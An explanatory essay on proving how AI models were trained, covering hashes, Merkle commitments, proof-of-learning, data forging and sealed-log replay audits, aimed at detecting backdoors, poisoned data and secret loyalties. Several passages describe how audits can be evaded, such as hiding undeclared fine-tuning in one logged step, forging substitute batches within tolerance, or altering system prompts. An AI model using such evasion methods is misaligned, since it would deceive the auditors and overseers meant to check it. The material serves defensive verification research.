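# Proving How an AI Model Was Trained, and What the Proof Reveals About Tampering With Its Values

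## What a claim about a model's training says, and who has to be convinced

An AI model's training provenance consists of the data, code, starting weights and computing steps that produced it. Developers make claims about it in technical reports and in documents for regulators. Verifying provenance means testing such a claim with evidence that does not depend on trusting whoever made it. The prover, usually the developer, makes the claim, and the verifier checks it.

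Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, mention several parties with reason to check claims about a model's training, including customers, regulators with rules about training data, and countries that do not believe each other's statements about military AI. According to the paper, all of them had to rely on the developer's reputation.

A verifier may especially want to rule out value tampering, meaning any deliberate, undisclosed change to what a model aims at or whom it serves. One form is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a phrase in the user's request. Another is a secret loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, from the research nonprofit Forethought, defines a model as having one when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and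 has not disclosed this.

### A training run

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that start out at random values. Training adjusts them. The training program takes a small portion of the data, called a batch, and computes a loss, a number for how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and moves each weight slightly the opposite way. One such update is a training step. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write it as

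W_i = W_{i−1} − η · ∇L_{i−1}

where W_i stands for the weights after step i, ∇L_{i−1} for the gradient of the average loss over the batch, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move.

Large runs use more elaborate update rules that also keep running averages of past gradients, called the optimizer state. Each step depends on these averages, so anyone who wants to recompute a step needs the optimizer state as well as the weights. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and often the optimizer state, so that they can resume after a crash instead of starting over.

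*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents a real training pipeline in unusual detail, because the Swiss public project behind it releases its data and code along with its weights. The smaller of its two models has 8 billion weights. It was first pretrained on 15 trillion tokens of text, learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The team then continued pretraining on about 4 trillion more tokens, which included images and audio, and taught the model to handle longer documents.

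Post-training, which shapes a pretrained model's conduct, came next. It began with supervised fine-tuning, which *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes as continued training on example conversations with the loss computed only on the assistant's replies. For the 8-billion-weight Apertus model, this stage used roughly 159 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the total, or about 38,000 steps if every sequence in every batch was full. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. After that, they tuned the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally trained it towards a published charter of principles.

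Reinforcement learning makes a claim about training harder to state because the run itself generates part of the text the model learns from. A developer can declare the prompts, scoring rule and random seeds beforehand, but cannot provide the full dataset until the run is over.

Real training histories also include restarts and discarded runs. The Apertus team discarded the optimizer state when it began continued pretraining, because the new image and audio vocabulary had none, and did so again at each increase in document length. It kept the state when it moved the larger model's run to more machines partway through a stage. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes Evon, a model whose developers discarded one continuation of fine-tuning because of a data-splitting error and rebuilt the curriculum. They then started the second pass over the data from a checkpoint partway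 through the first, with fresh optimizer state. A released model's history is thus one path through a tree of runs, and a complete claim has to identify that path.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle roots

Most of the methods for checking a claim begin by making the developer fix its story early. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 standard. The same file always gives the same hash, a change of a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. A developer who publishes the hash of a dataset in March therefore cannot present a different dataset in June as the original. A hash used like this is a commitment: it fixes the data without revealing them. (If the file is short or easy to guess, an outsider could hash guesses and compare, so careful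 schemes mix in a secret random number.)

A training set may hold millions of files, and a verifier may want to ask about only one. Suppose there are just four, A, B, C and D. The developer hashes each file, then hashes the hashes in pairs, then hashes the two results together:

- h_A = H(A), h_B = H(B), h_C = H(C), h_D = H(D)
- h_AB = H(h_A, h_B), h_CD = H(h_C, h_D)
- root = H(h_AB, h_CD)

The last value is the Merkle root, the only one the developer publishes. Later, a verifier asks whether C belonged to the set. The developer hands over C and two hashes, h_D and h_AB. The verifier hashes C, combines the result with h_D to get h_CD, combines that with h_AB, and compares the outcome with the published root. An altered C would produce a different root. The verifier learns nothing about the contents of the other files, and the check needs little computation even for large sets. For a million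 files, it takes 20 hashes besides the file itself.

This establishes that C was in the set the developer committed to, but not that the training run read C, or that it didn't also read a fifth file that nobody hashed. To prevent anyone from rewriting the record later, *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes entering dataset hashes in an append-only public log before training begins.

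Hashes also identify finished models. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that produces signed inventories of training jobs, so a verifier can compare a model file and a dataset with the recorded hashes and detect any later alteration. Matching hashes alone do not prove that the model was trained on that dataset. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a scheme in which the provider commits to the dataset and the weights, then proves that training on the dataset produced those weights. Generating that proof is the most computationally demanding step.

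### Why the weights and the developer's word are not enough

A verifier cannot read a model's training history off its finished weights, because the weights file holds only the end values. Each training step adds a small change to a running total, and the individual changes cannot be recovered from that total. Jia and colleagues point out that many sequences of steps can lead from a given start to a given end. False histories can also be very easy to write. Choi and colleagues give the example of a developer who declares that the run's starting weights were identical to the final ones. A verifier therefore has to restrict which histories count, for instance by requiring starting weights generated from a random seed that the developer could not choose to its own advantage. Training does leave statistical traces of the data in the weights, but Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a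 policy report on protecting models from sabotage and subversion, warn that poisoned data, meaning examples inserted to produce a behaviour nobody has told the overseers about, can bias a model while "leaving no obvious fingerprints in the final system".

The usual remedy is to ask the developer, which works if the developer is both honest and well informed. The Apertus project shows that an honest developer can be misinformed. Xu and colleagues report that their first run for the smaller model silently left out the English quality-web, mathematics and code portions of the training text. The files were scattered over personal directories with no single list, and the launch scripts included only some of them. The model's text ability fell, and the team discarded the run. If the team had released the model with a description taken from the plan, the description would have been false even though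 nobody had lied.

If the developer itself is the suspect, its own account of the training has no value as evidence, because a developer that tampered would give the same account as one that did not. Hashing the training log does not fix this by itself, because a false log also has a valid hash.

A verifier could repeat the whole training run, but Choi and colleagues object that a government doing this routinely would spend as much on computing as all the developers it audits combined. Hardware noise also keeps two runs from ending in identical weights. Choi and colleagues look instead for checks that need only a small fraction of the computation used in training, and they acknowledge that such checks will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few items. That may be tolerable for ordinary compliance questions, but it is a serious gap for value tampering,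 because planting a behaviour can take very little data.

### Three adversaries

Banerjee and Aarne sort potential attackers by identity and motive into states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist groups. For provenance, it is more useful to sort them by how much of the training record they control.

An outsider who plants data does not control the training process. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put malicious text into public code repositories. DeepSeek R1 was later trained on that text, which let users get around the model's safety rules. Such attackers cannot tell whether their text will survive the developer's filters. The developer is the victim and has every reason to keep honest records, but those records will list the poisoned file as an ordinary entry.

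Poisoning post-training data generally takes inside access, since most of it is private, and an insider can also study the filters and write examples that pass them. The insider may be an employee or an intruder with stolen credentials, and an AI agent that helps to train its successor would be in the same position. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. But the company and the verifier both want to detect an insider's tampering, and a hash stored beyond the insider's reach can expose later changes to data or weights.

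The leadership that owns the pipeline is the hardest case. Banerjee and Aarne treat executives as a kind of insider, but observe that they can often override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need and may influence internal reviews. In this case the prover is the adversary and owns every log and signing key. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, design their system for roughly this situation, assuming a malicious trainer with full control of the training script, the data pipeline, memory and storage. Even so, their fast implementation relies on the trainer being unable to crack the scrambled software that does the signing. Every method needs something outside the adversary's control, and methods differ largely in what that is.

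### Two questions

A verifier needs to know whether the developer produced the model as declared, and whether the declared procedure would itself give the model hidden values. The first question has a definite answer, because running the code on the data from the starting weights either produces these weights, up to rounding differences, or does not. The second requires predicting what a model learns from its training, and nobody has a general method for that. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) considers the related task of verifying that a developer trained a model to follow a particular constitution, a document setting out how the model should behave. It concludes that verified training records could in principle provide the information, but that how to do this in practice is an open problem, partly because models may not have precisely defined goals.

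Whether a model was trained as claimed and whether its training gave someone a hidden advantage are separate questions. The discarded Apertus run departed from its plan but gave nobody's interests a hidden advantage. A developer could also train on a few hundred conversations slanted towards its founder, log every step truthfully, and pass a perfect check of the computation. The two questions are still connected. Choi and colleagues argue that an auditor who knows the training data can aim tests of the model much better. But unless the auditor also knows that the disclosed data are the real data, those tests may be based on a dataset that had nothing to do with the model.

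### Five places of tampering

Tampering can enter at five places, and evidence that settles the matter for one may be worthless for the next.

1. Weights swapped after training. The declared run is honest throughout, but an engineer copies the last checkpoint, fine-tunes it for an afternoon on private conversations and loads the result onto the company's servers. Comparing the hash of the served weights with that of the last declared checkpoint would reveal the swap, which is why Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed checkpoints.

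2. Undeclared steps or data. In a lineage with abandoned branches like Evon's, a dishonest developer could report a branch as discarded and then release a model that descends from it. The final hash matches the declared final checkpoint, and the falsehood lies in the account of how that checkpoint came about.

3. Harmful content inside declared data. A code repository containing planted text stands on the data list, its hash is under the Merkle root, and the run read it exactly as declared. The commitment has fixed the poison along with everything else.

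4. The declared objective or recipe itself. Suppose that a judge model scores candidate answers against a written rubric, and training favours the winners. Someone adds a sentence to the rubric that rewards flattering treatment of one politician. The rubric is among the files given to the verifier and every step recomputes correctly, but nobody has mentioned what the sentence is for. Had the developer announced the preference openly, it would be what *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls an overt loyalty, which public scrutiny and market pressure can address.

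5. Parts outside the weights. When a conversation with Apertus 1.5 has no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's first message), the released template inserts a short default that names the model and the kinds of input it accepts. Whoever runs the service could replace this text with an instruction to favour a sponsor or, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest, with the password for a backdoor. The weights stay the same, and any proof about them remains valid. *Secretly Loyal AIs* names document-retrieval systems and tools as further targets of this sort.

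An outsider can generally only get harmful content into declared data. An insider may manage a swap, an undeclared step or a changed system prompt, though a new objective is harder to hide from colleagues who work on it every day. The leadership can use any of these five methods, and it needs to fake the least when the tampering is in the declared data or the declared recipe, because then the training record can be entirely true.

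## Proof-of-learning: checking a logged run by recomputing parts of it

If repeating a whole training run is too expensive, a verifier can ask the developer to keep a log and then recompute a few pieces of it. Jia and colleagues introduced this idea in 2021 as proof-of-learning. One use is in ownership disputes, where someone steals a finished model and claims to have trained it. A court could then decide between the two parties by asking for a record of the run, which the true owner has and the thief, with only the final weights, does not. The other use is outsourced training, where a model owner sends training steps to other people's machines and wants to know that the results are correct.

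The paper assumes that the thief wants to save money. It counts a forged log as dishonest only if making it takes less computation than training the model, and does not treat a thief who pays for a full run as a threat. But a developer that wants to conceal tampering has already paid for the training, holds the whole record and may be willing to spend more.

### What the log holds and how a verifier checks it

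The log has four parts:

- checkpoints of the weights, one every k steps
- the indices of the training examples in each batch
- a signature of those examples, in practice a hash
- the settings, such as the learning rate at each step, the optimizer, the loss function and the model's architecture

The developer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. The data can stay private until the verifier asks for particular batches. In that case, the signatures stop the developer from putting together a dataset afterwards to fit the log.

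The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the run began from random weights, the verifier applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures whether a set of numbers looks like a sample from a stated distribution, to each layer of the network. This rules out a trivial forgery in which the run starts at its own final weights. At least one layer no longer looked random after an average of seven training steps on one of the paper's networks and after a single step on the other, although the networks were still barely better than guessing. If the run started from an earlier model, the verifier also needs that model's log, and so on back to a random start.

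The verifier then loads a logged checkpoint W_t, trains for k steps on the logged batches with the logged settings, and arrives at its own weights W′_{t+k}. It accepts the interval if

d(W_{t+k}, W′_{t+k}) ≤ ε

where d is a distance, such as ordinary Euclidean distance, and ε is the tolerance (Jia and colleagues write it δ). The check concerns only the arithmetic, so a planted file among the declared batches passes with the rest.

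To save computation, the verifier recomputes only some of the intervals between checkpoints. For each epoch, or full pass through the data, it picks the Q intervals in which the weights moved farthest. Honest steps tend to be small, and a forger who takes a shortcut usually has to move the weights a long way in at least one interval. Jia and colleagues tested this on a crude forgery that joined a short genuine run to a stolen model. At the join, the weights jumped about as far as the distance between two unrelated models, and checking the single largest move in each epoch was enough to find the forgery. Recomputing the same number of steps at random would have found it only once in 390 attempts. The paper still suggests adding some random checks, since a forger may know which rule the verifier follows.

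### Measurements on small networks

The experiments trained two image classifiers, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 small training images. Each network trained for 200 epochs in batches of 128 images, or 390 steps per epoch and 78,000 steps in total.

Jia and colleagues express the reproduction error as a fraction of the distance between two models trained separately on the same data from different random starts. An error near 1 means the recomputed model is no closer to the original than a separately trained one. For ResNet-20, recomputing a single step gave an error of 0.001, while recomputing the whole run from the same starting weights and with the same batches gave 0.955. Switching the software to deterministic operations lowered the whole-run error to 0.569, but it also slowed training considerably and reduced accuracy by more than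 one percentage point. For ResNet-50, deterministic operations did not reduce the error.

The intervals therefore have to be short. Shortening them increases storage but reduces the computation needed for verification. The table applies the paper's formulas to ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 weights, assuming four bytes per weight and one check per epoch (Q = 1).

| Checkpoint every | Checkpoints kept | Storage | Steps to recompute | Share of training cost | Share of the data the verifier sees |
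|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 78,000 | 84 GB | 200 | 0.3% | 40% |
| 12 steps | 6,500 | 7 GB | 2,400 | 3% | 99.8% |
| 390 steps (one epoch) | 200 | 0.2 GB | 78,000 | 100% | 100% |

Jia and colleagues point out that many people already save a checkpoint every epoch, so logging at this interval needs no extra storage, and that the error stays well below that of recomputing the whole run. But with one interval per epoch and one check per epoch, as in the bottom row, the verifier repeats the entire training. Saving the weights at half the precision halves the storage and adds very little error.

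The last column matters for a developer with private data. Over 200 epochs the verifier keeps drawing different batches, so it sees nearly every image even when it recomputes only 3 per cent of the steps. If a run reads its data only once, the verifier sees only the share it recomputes.

None of these experiments involved a language model. Supervised fine-tuning of the 8-billion-weight Apertus model took roughly 38,000 steps. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint is 16 GB, so a log of every step would need about 600 terabytes and a log of every hundredth step about 6 terabytes, not counting the optimizer state. The model also went through about six stages of training, each of which would need its own log. Jia and colleagues warn that an honest developer's chances of passing multiply along such a chain. If each log passed 99 per cent of the time, all six would pass about 94 per cent of the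 time.

### Rounding and the tolerance

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics chip splits large sums among many parallel units and may combine the parts in whatever order they finish. Other chips and software libraries divide the work differently.

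Each step then starts from slightly different weights, and the differences build up. Jia and colleagues model this by adding a random noise term z_t to the update rule:

W_{t+1} = W_t − η · ∇L_t + z_t

"Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" assumes that the noise at each step is independent of the others and follows the same distribution. It proves that the entropy of the run, a measure of how uncertain its path is, then grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially. This is why the verifier restarts from a logged checkpoint each time, and why the check must allow some error even when the developer is honest.

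Because of rounding differences, the developer also has to store the weights of each checkpoint, not just a short hash of them. A verifier who compared ordinary hashes would reject honest developers, since even a tiny difference in the weights changes the hash. Jia and colleagues consider hashes that agree when their inputs are close, but these need an error bound that works for every choice of interval and number of checks, which the paper leaves to future work.

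A tolerance has to exceed the largest honest error and stay below the distance between unrelated models. For single steps of ResNet-20, that allows any value between 0.001 and 1, and Jia and colleagues suggest that the law might prescribe the acceptable range. Whatever value the verifier picks, a small enough discrepancy passes whether it comes from rounding, a changed setting or a replaced training example. Because each check starts from the developer's own checkpoint, the tolerance limits deviation within one interval but not over the whole run.

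All seven original authors later joined a new lead author to attack their own scheme. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) forged logs that passed the original check and took less computation to produce than honest training.

### Why nobody can yet prove the check secure

Fang and colleagues asked whether anyone could prove a repaired version of the check secure, and concluded that nobody can at present. They trace the security of proof-of-learning to three assumptions, each of which involves aspects of neural network training that researchers do not yet understand.

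One assumption, called reproducibility, is that each honest step has a bound on how far a recomputation can stray. The original scheme used the same bound for every step because it assumed the same noise at every step. Fang and colleagues call this an oversimplification and look for the tightest bound for each step. They prove that this bound exists if the noise varies continuously. As a ball around the average of all possible honest results grows, the share of those results inside it rises smoothly from none to all, so there must be a smallest ball that contains, say, 99 per cent of them. The radius of that ball is the bound. Nobody can calculate it, though, because it depends on the chips and libraries used for the step, and no exact model of their noise exists.

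They also prove that, for any given distribution of forged steps, there is a largest tolerance that keeps the share of accepted forgeries below a chosen level. If honest steps need a larger tolerance than that, no setting can both accept the honest steps and keep forgeries below that level. As a partial improvement, they make the tolerance proportional to the size of the update, which also limits how much the recomputed update can differ in direction from the logged one. Honest noise should mostly preserve the direction, because noise that kept reversing the updates would have ruined the training. This rule stopped every attack known at the time. It is still unknown whether it is the best possible rule, or whether an adversary could get past the best rule.

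Checking only some of the steps assumes that the chosen subset is representative, meaning that if any update in the whole run is invalid, at least one update in the subset is invalid too. The complete run meets this condition, but checking all of it saves the verifier no work. Finding a smaller subset would require knowing which updates were indispensable for reaching the final weights, or which could not have occurred if earlier ones had been wrong. Researchers who study training algorithms have worked on similar questions without settling them. Choosing the largest updates does not work, because it ignores how updates depend on one another. A few undeclared steps could be anywhere among tens of thousands, and the verifier has no guidance from optimization theory on where to look.

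The remaining assumption, cheapness, is that knowing the final weights does not help anyone to produce a valid log at a discount. If F is any method that takes the dataset D and the final weights W_T and returns a valid log, and C is the cost of making a log, the assumption reads

E[C(F(D, W_T))] ≥ E[C(P)]

where P is a log from honest training and E denotes the average over the randomness of the process. With a bowl-shaped loss there is a single lowest point, and everyone who trains for long enough arrives there. The loss of a deep network has many low points and many routes to each. Fang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 repeatedly with the same data and settings, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The resulting models lay on average 71.5 apart, while the weights of a single model lie only about 55.5 from zero. An honest run will therefore almost never end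 at somebody else's weights by accident. Whether a forger who knows those weights can find a cheap route to them is an open problem in learning theory.

Fang and colleagues made some progress on it. They show that a method of forging logs that takes little compute would, under certain conditions, produce logs from a narrow set that honest training rarely reaches, which might one day help a verifier recognize them. They also tried to steer fully valid training towards known weights and failed, but they treat this as evidence rather than proof, since a better training algorithm might succeed.

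The three assumptions are not equally important for provenance. The assumption that forging a proof takes at least as much computation as training protects a model's owner from a thief. It does little against a developer that trained the model itself and wants to misdescribe the run, because that developer doesn't need to save computation.

### Different data, nearly the same update

Some of the same researchers had studied a developer in this position a year earlier. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) considers a company asked to remove a person's data from a trained model, as privacy law may entitle that person to request. The company could retrain without the data and show the new log as proof. But it could also replace the entries in its old log that involve the person's data. Thudi and colleagues stress that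 this is not an attack on proof-of-learning in its original role, where the adversary is a thief without the log.

Their central concept is forgeability. Let g be the update rule, w_i the weights before step i, and x_i the batch at that step. A log is valid within ε if

d(w_{i+1}, g(w_i, x_i)) ≤ ε

at every step. A dataset D′ forges a dataset D if, for every log that D produces without error, there is another log with exactly the same weights whose batches all come from D′ and which is valid within ε. The two datasets are forgeable if this works in both directions. When ε is zero, two datasets are forgeable only if they can lead to the same sequences of weights.

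A model with one weight shows how this can happen. It predicts y as wx, the loss is ½(wx − y)², w is currently 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The gradient for one example is (wx − y)x. Batch A contains the examples (x = 1, y = −2) and (x = 1, y = 0), with gradients 3 and 1. Their average is 2, so the step moves w to 0.8. Batch B contains (2, 1) and (1, −1.02), with gradients 2 and 2.02. Their average is 2.01, so the step moves w to 0.799.

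Suppose the developer wants to hide the example (1, −2). It trains on batch A but logs batch B, and leaves the logged weight at 0.8. A verifier who recomputes the step from batch B gets 0.799 and, with a tolerance of 0.002, accepts the step.

Real models have millions or billions of weights, and a substitute batch has to come close to the original update across all of them at once. Averaging makes this easier. If the updates from single examples have total variance σ², the average over a batch of b examples has variance σ²/b. Thudi and colleagues use this to show that the chance of a batch average lying further than ε from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bε²). With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 10 per cent for a batch of 1,000 examples and 1 per cent for a batch of 10,000. Two batches that each lie within 0.1 of the mean lie within 0.2 of each other, whatever examples they contain. Large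 batches from the same source therefore tend towards the same update.

Thudi and colleagues tested this on LeNet5, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, at a learning rate of 0.01. They found substitute batches that left out a chosen digit and still produced weights about one millionth away from the logged ones, before hardware noise. When they could choose from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the error stayed below one ten-thousandth. These errors are small partly because the low learning rate multiplies every update by 0.01. A single honest step of ResNet-20 had an absolute error of roughly 0.07. The networks differ, so the comparison is loose, but a substitution as close as those on LeNet5 could easily fall within a tolerance of that size.

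These results do not carry over directly to poisoned data, because the mathematics assumes that both datasets come from the same source and the experiments removed ordinary digits. A planted example is meant to push the weights somewhere that ordinary examples would not, so its substitutes would have to imitate that push at every step where it appears. This work did not test how hard that would be for a language model. Still, a log that passes within a tolerance shows only that the listed data could have produced nearly these steps, and other data may have produced them. Thudi and colleagues add that nobody can therefore use such a log alone to trace a model's faults to particular examples.

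The argument depends on the tolerance being above zero. Thudi and colleagues assume it is, because floating-point arithmetic does not allow a verifier to demand perfect agreement. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) considers the case of zero tolerance. It defines exact forging as finding two batches that differ in at least one example and have identical gradients. Each pixel in an ordinary digital image takes one of 256 values, so the number of possible batches is finite, and a forger could in principle try them all. In practice there are far too many to try. Even a single greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 256^784 possible versions, a number with nearly 1,900 digits. The paper reports that exhaustive search fails even for small cases, and notes that a matching batch may not exist.

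This makes exact comparison look much safer, but the failure of exhaustive search is little evidence that methods exploiting a network's structure would also fail. Thudi and colleagues also observe that computers store weights with finite precision, so weights that are close enough become identical once stored. Two batches with slightly different gradients might therefore produce the same stored weights, if every weight rounds the same way.

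### Committing early and comparing bit for bit

One response is to make the developer commit to the complete log before anyone chooses the steps to check. The developer publishes a Merkle root over the checkpoints, batches and settings, and the verifier then picks steps, ideally by a random draw that the developer could not predict. Fang and colleagues recommend this kind of commitment for the data, since a forger must then have false data ready for every step, not just the ones the verifier requests. They also argue that publishing the data, which the original paper preferred, is unnecessary because the developer can send the requested batches through a secure channel.

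A developer who commits to an account of its training early can't adjust that account to the verifier's questions, but it can still commit to a false one. Thudi and colleagues considered forbidding any change to a log, and objected that the owner could create a new one. A rule that allowed only one training run might help, but would be hard to enforce. How much a commitment achieves therefore depends on when the developer makes it. Later systems with sealed records have the developer commit during the run, which leaves less time to prepare a substitute.

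The other response is to remove the tolerance and compare the weights bit for bit. This requires the verifier's machine to round exactly as the developer's did, and the deterministic software that Jia and colleagues tried in 2021 fell well short of that. Where later methods achieve it, any discrepancy counts as a failure, so there is no tolerance to hide a substituted batch, as there was in the one-weight example. Hashes also become usable again, and a 32-byte hash for each of the 78,000 steps of the ResNet-20 run would take 2.5 megabytes, compared with 84 gigabytes for the weights.

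## Sealed records and random audits: what recent systems detect and cost

Several systems from 2026 build on committing to the complete log before a random draw picks the steps to check. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes such a procedure in detail for a client who hires an outside provider to fine-tune a model and wants to know whether the provider did the work as ordered. A regulator could use the same procedure to check a developer.

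### From commitment to replay

1. Commit to the specification and the data. Before training, the two sides fix the hash of the starting model, the training settings, the Merkle root of the dataset and the rule for choosing steps to check.
2. Chain the steps. For each step, the provider writes a short record with hashes of the complete training state before and after the step, a hash of the batch, and a hash of the previous record. It also saves a checkpoint every few steps.
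3. Seal the record. After the last step, the provider hands over the hash of the last record, a Merkle root over all the records and the hash of the final weights. The verifier acknowledges them and notes the time.
4. Draw the steps. A randomness beacon is a public service that issues a fresh random number at regular intervals. The verifier takes the first number issued after the seal, mixes it with the hash of the chain, and uses the result to pick steps.
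5. Restore and replay. If the draw picks step 34 and the provider saved a checkpoint every five steps, it hands over the checkpoint from step 30 and the batches for steps 31 to 34. The verifier checks these files against their hashes and recomputes the four steps.
6. Compare. Every recomputed state must match its recorded hash. A missing file counts as a failure.

The chain makes the record hard to edit. If the provider rewrites record 500, its hash changes, so record 501 no longer matches it, and the mismatch carries through to the seal. The provider also cannot add training between two steps without leaving a trace, because step 501 must start from the state that step 500 produced. Each part of the record prevents a particular kind of cheating. When Xia and colleagues left out the hash of the specification, a provider could swap the starting model unnoticed. Without the batch hash it could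 use undeclared batches, and without the checkpoint hash it could forge the last stretch of the run.

The verifier also needs to replay every step from the checkpoint. In one small test, the team forged the update at step 7 and had the verifier check steps 8 and 10. An earlier version of the checking program accepted both steps because they follow correctly from the forged result. The current version replays from the checkpoint at step 5, reaches the forged step, and rejects it.

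In *SciCheck*, a framework for checking scientific training runs, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) reveal the random draws one epoch at a time so that the trainer can delete checkpoints that weren't drawn. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But they point out that once the planned number of draws has appeared, the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. One remedy is to give every segment the same independent chance of a check, so that the trainer can't predict later draws from earlier ones. The protocol also never checks that each segment starts where the previous one stopped, or that the last one produced the model handed in. A cheat could therefore train one model honestly, commit to that run, and hand in a different model. Comparing the hashes where segments meet would prevent this.

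A developer could also prepare several sealed records and submit the one with the most favorable random draw, so the verifier must accept only one seal per run. The working version of ReplayAudit draws its random numbers on a local machine after sealing and doesn't yet use the public beacon. It checks batches by hash and position but doesn't yet prove that they belong to the committed dataset.

### The chance of catching an altered step

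Let p be the chance that the verifier replays any given step, and k the number of steps that the developer altered. One altered step escapes with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all k escape with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In a run of a million steps, a verifier who replays 1 per cent recomputes about 10,000 of them.

| Altered steps | Chance of catching at least one |
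|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 459 | 99% |

The 459 steps in the last row are less than 0.05 per cent of the run. An audit this small is effective against someone who wants to save money, because skipping a worthwhile amount of work means faking many steps. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of a run is fake, checking 29 randomly drawn segments exposes it 95 per cent of the time, however long the run is. They tested the formula by checking 10 segments per run on networks of up to 500,000 weights. Runs with a tenth of their steps faked passed 31 to 49 per cent of the time, against a predicted maximum of 35 per cent, and runs with half their steps faked never passed. The 49 per cent figure came almost entirely from unlucky draws.

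Someone can plant a behaviour while altering few records, and an audit's chance of catching them depends on k, the number of altered records, rather than on the amount of tampering. Suppose a developer pauses after step 600,000, fine-tunes the model for a thousand undeclared steps on private conversations, and logs the result as the outcome of step 600,001. Every later step follows correctly from the one before, so the record contains only one false step, and an audit of 1 per cent of the steps has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Nguyen and colleagues report the same weakness in their own system, which would catch a single tampered segment only 1.5 to 12 per cent of the time.

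Replaying from checkpoints makes little difference. With a checkpoint every five steps, the verifier recomputes an average of three steps per draw, which triples both the coverage and the work. A developer who knows the schedule can also put the false step at the end of an interval, where few draws reach it.

An attacker could also keep the recorded number of steps and poison the data in a few of them. Supervised fine-tuning of the 8-billion-weight Apertus model used about 4 million tokens per step, so several hundred planted conversations of a thousand tokens each would fit into one batch. One step may not be enough for the model to learn from them, because the learning rate limits how far a step moves the weights. Raising the learning rate to compensate would make the step look unusual.

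The verifier can respond by checking some parts of the run more heavily than others. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for less than 1 per cent of Apertus's training tokens. If each token takes about the same computing to process at every stage, replaying all of that fine-tuning would take less computing than replaying a random 1 per cent of the whole run. An exact comparison would then catch any altered fine-tuning step. The attacker would have to hide the change in pretraining instead, and the change would have to survive all later training.

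### Using the provider's own figures to choose steps

Xia and colleagues try to direct the checks towards suspicious steps. The provider's records include the loss at each step and the size of the weight update. For step i, let d_i be the change in loss since the previous step and u_i the size of the update. The verifier computes

a_i = |d_i − median(d)| / b(d) + |u_i − median(u)| / b(u)

where b measures the typical spread of each quantity over the run. It ranks the steps by this score, takes about 80 per cent of its draws from the top 15 per cent, and takes the others from all remaining steps. The score decides only where to look. A strange value isn't evidence of cheating, and the replay settles whether the step is correct.

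The experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. This keeps checkpoints small, at about 61 megabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. Hashing the state and writing the records added less than 1 per cent to the time per step, while making the arithmetic repeatable added between 13 and 50 per cent at this size.

In the main test, the team fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight model for 100 steps and planted three deviations: a false loss report at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The verifier was given ten randomly drawn steps. It accepted the first seven and stopped at step 35, where the recorded update size was 0 but the replay produced 0.085. Step 51 was also in the draw but went unchecked because the verifier had already stopped. When the team directed the verifier to steps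 19 and 51, it rejected both. The random audit therefore caught one deviation in one draw, while the two directed checks show that replay works when the right step is checked. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training, which is a large share of the training time but not surprising for such a short run.

Xia and colleagues measured the savings from guided sampling on a smaller model with 1.5 billion weights, also trained for 100 steps. They worked out how many draws each method needed for a 90 per cent chance of picking an altered step, then timed audits with that many draws on the same honest run.

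| Deviation | Altered steps in the top 15% | Draws, uniform | Draws, guided | Audit time, uniform | Audit time, guided | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × 4 at 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | 265 s | 135 s | −49% |
| Learning rate × 4 at 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | 189 s | 63 s | −67% |
| Update skipped at 5 steps | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | 265 s | 365 s | +38% |

The team set these numbers of draws using its knowledge of which steps it had altered, which a real verifier would not have. The figures show how much guidance can save when the ranking is good, but not how a verifier could tell beforehand whether it will be. In the third row, the ranking missed all the skipped updates, and the verifier used most of its draws on unaltered steps.

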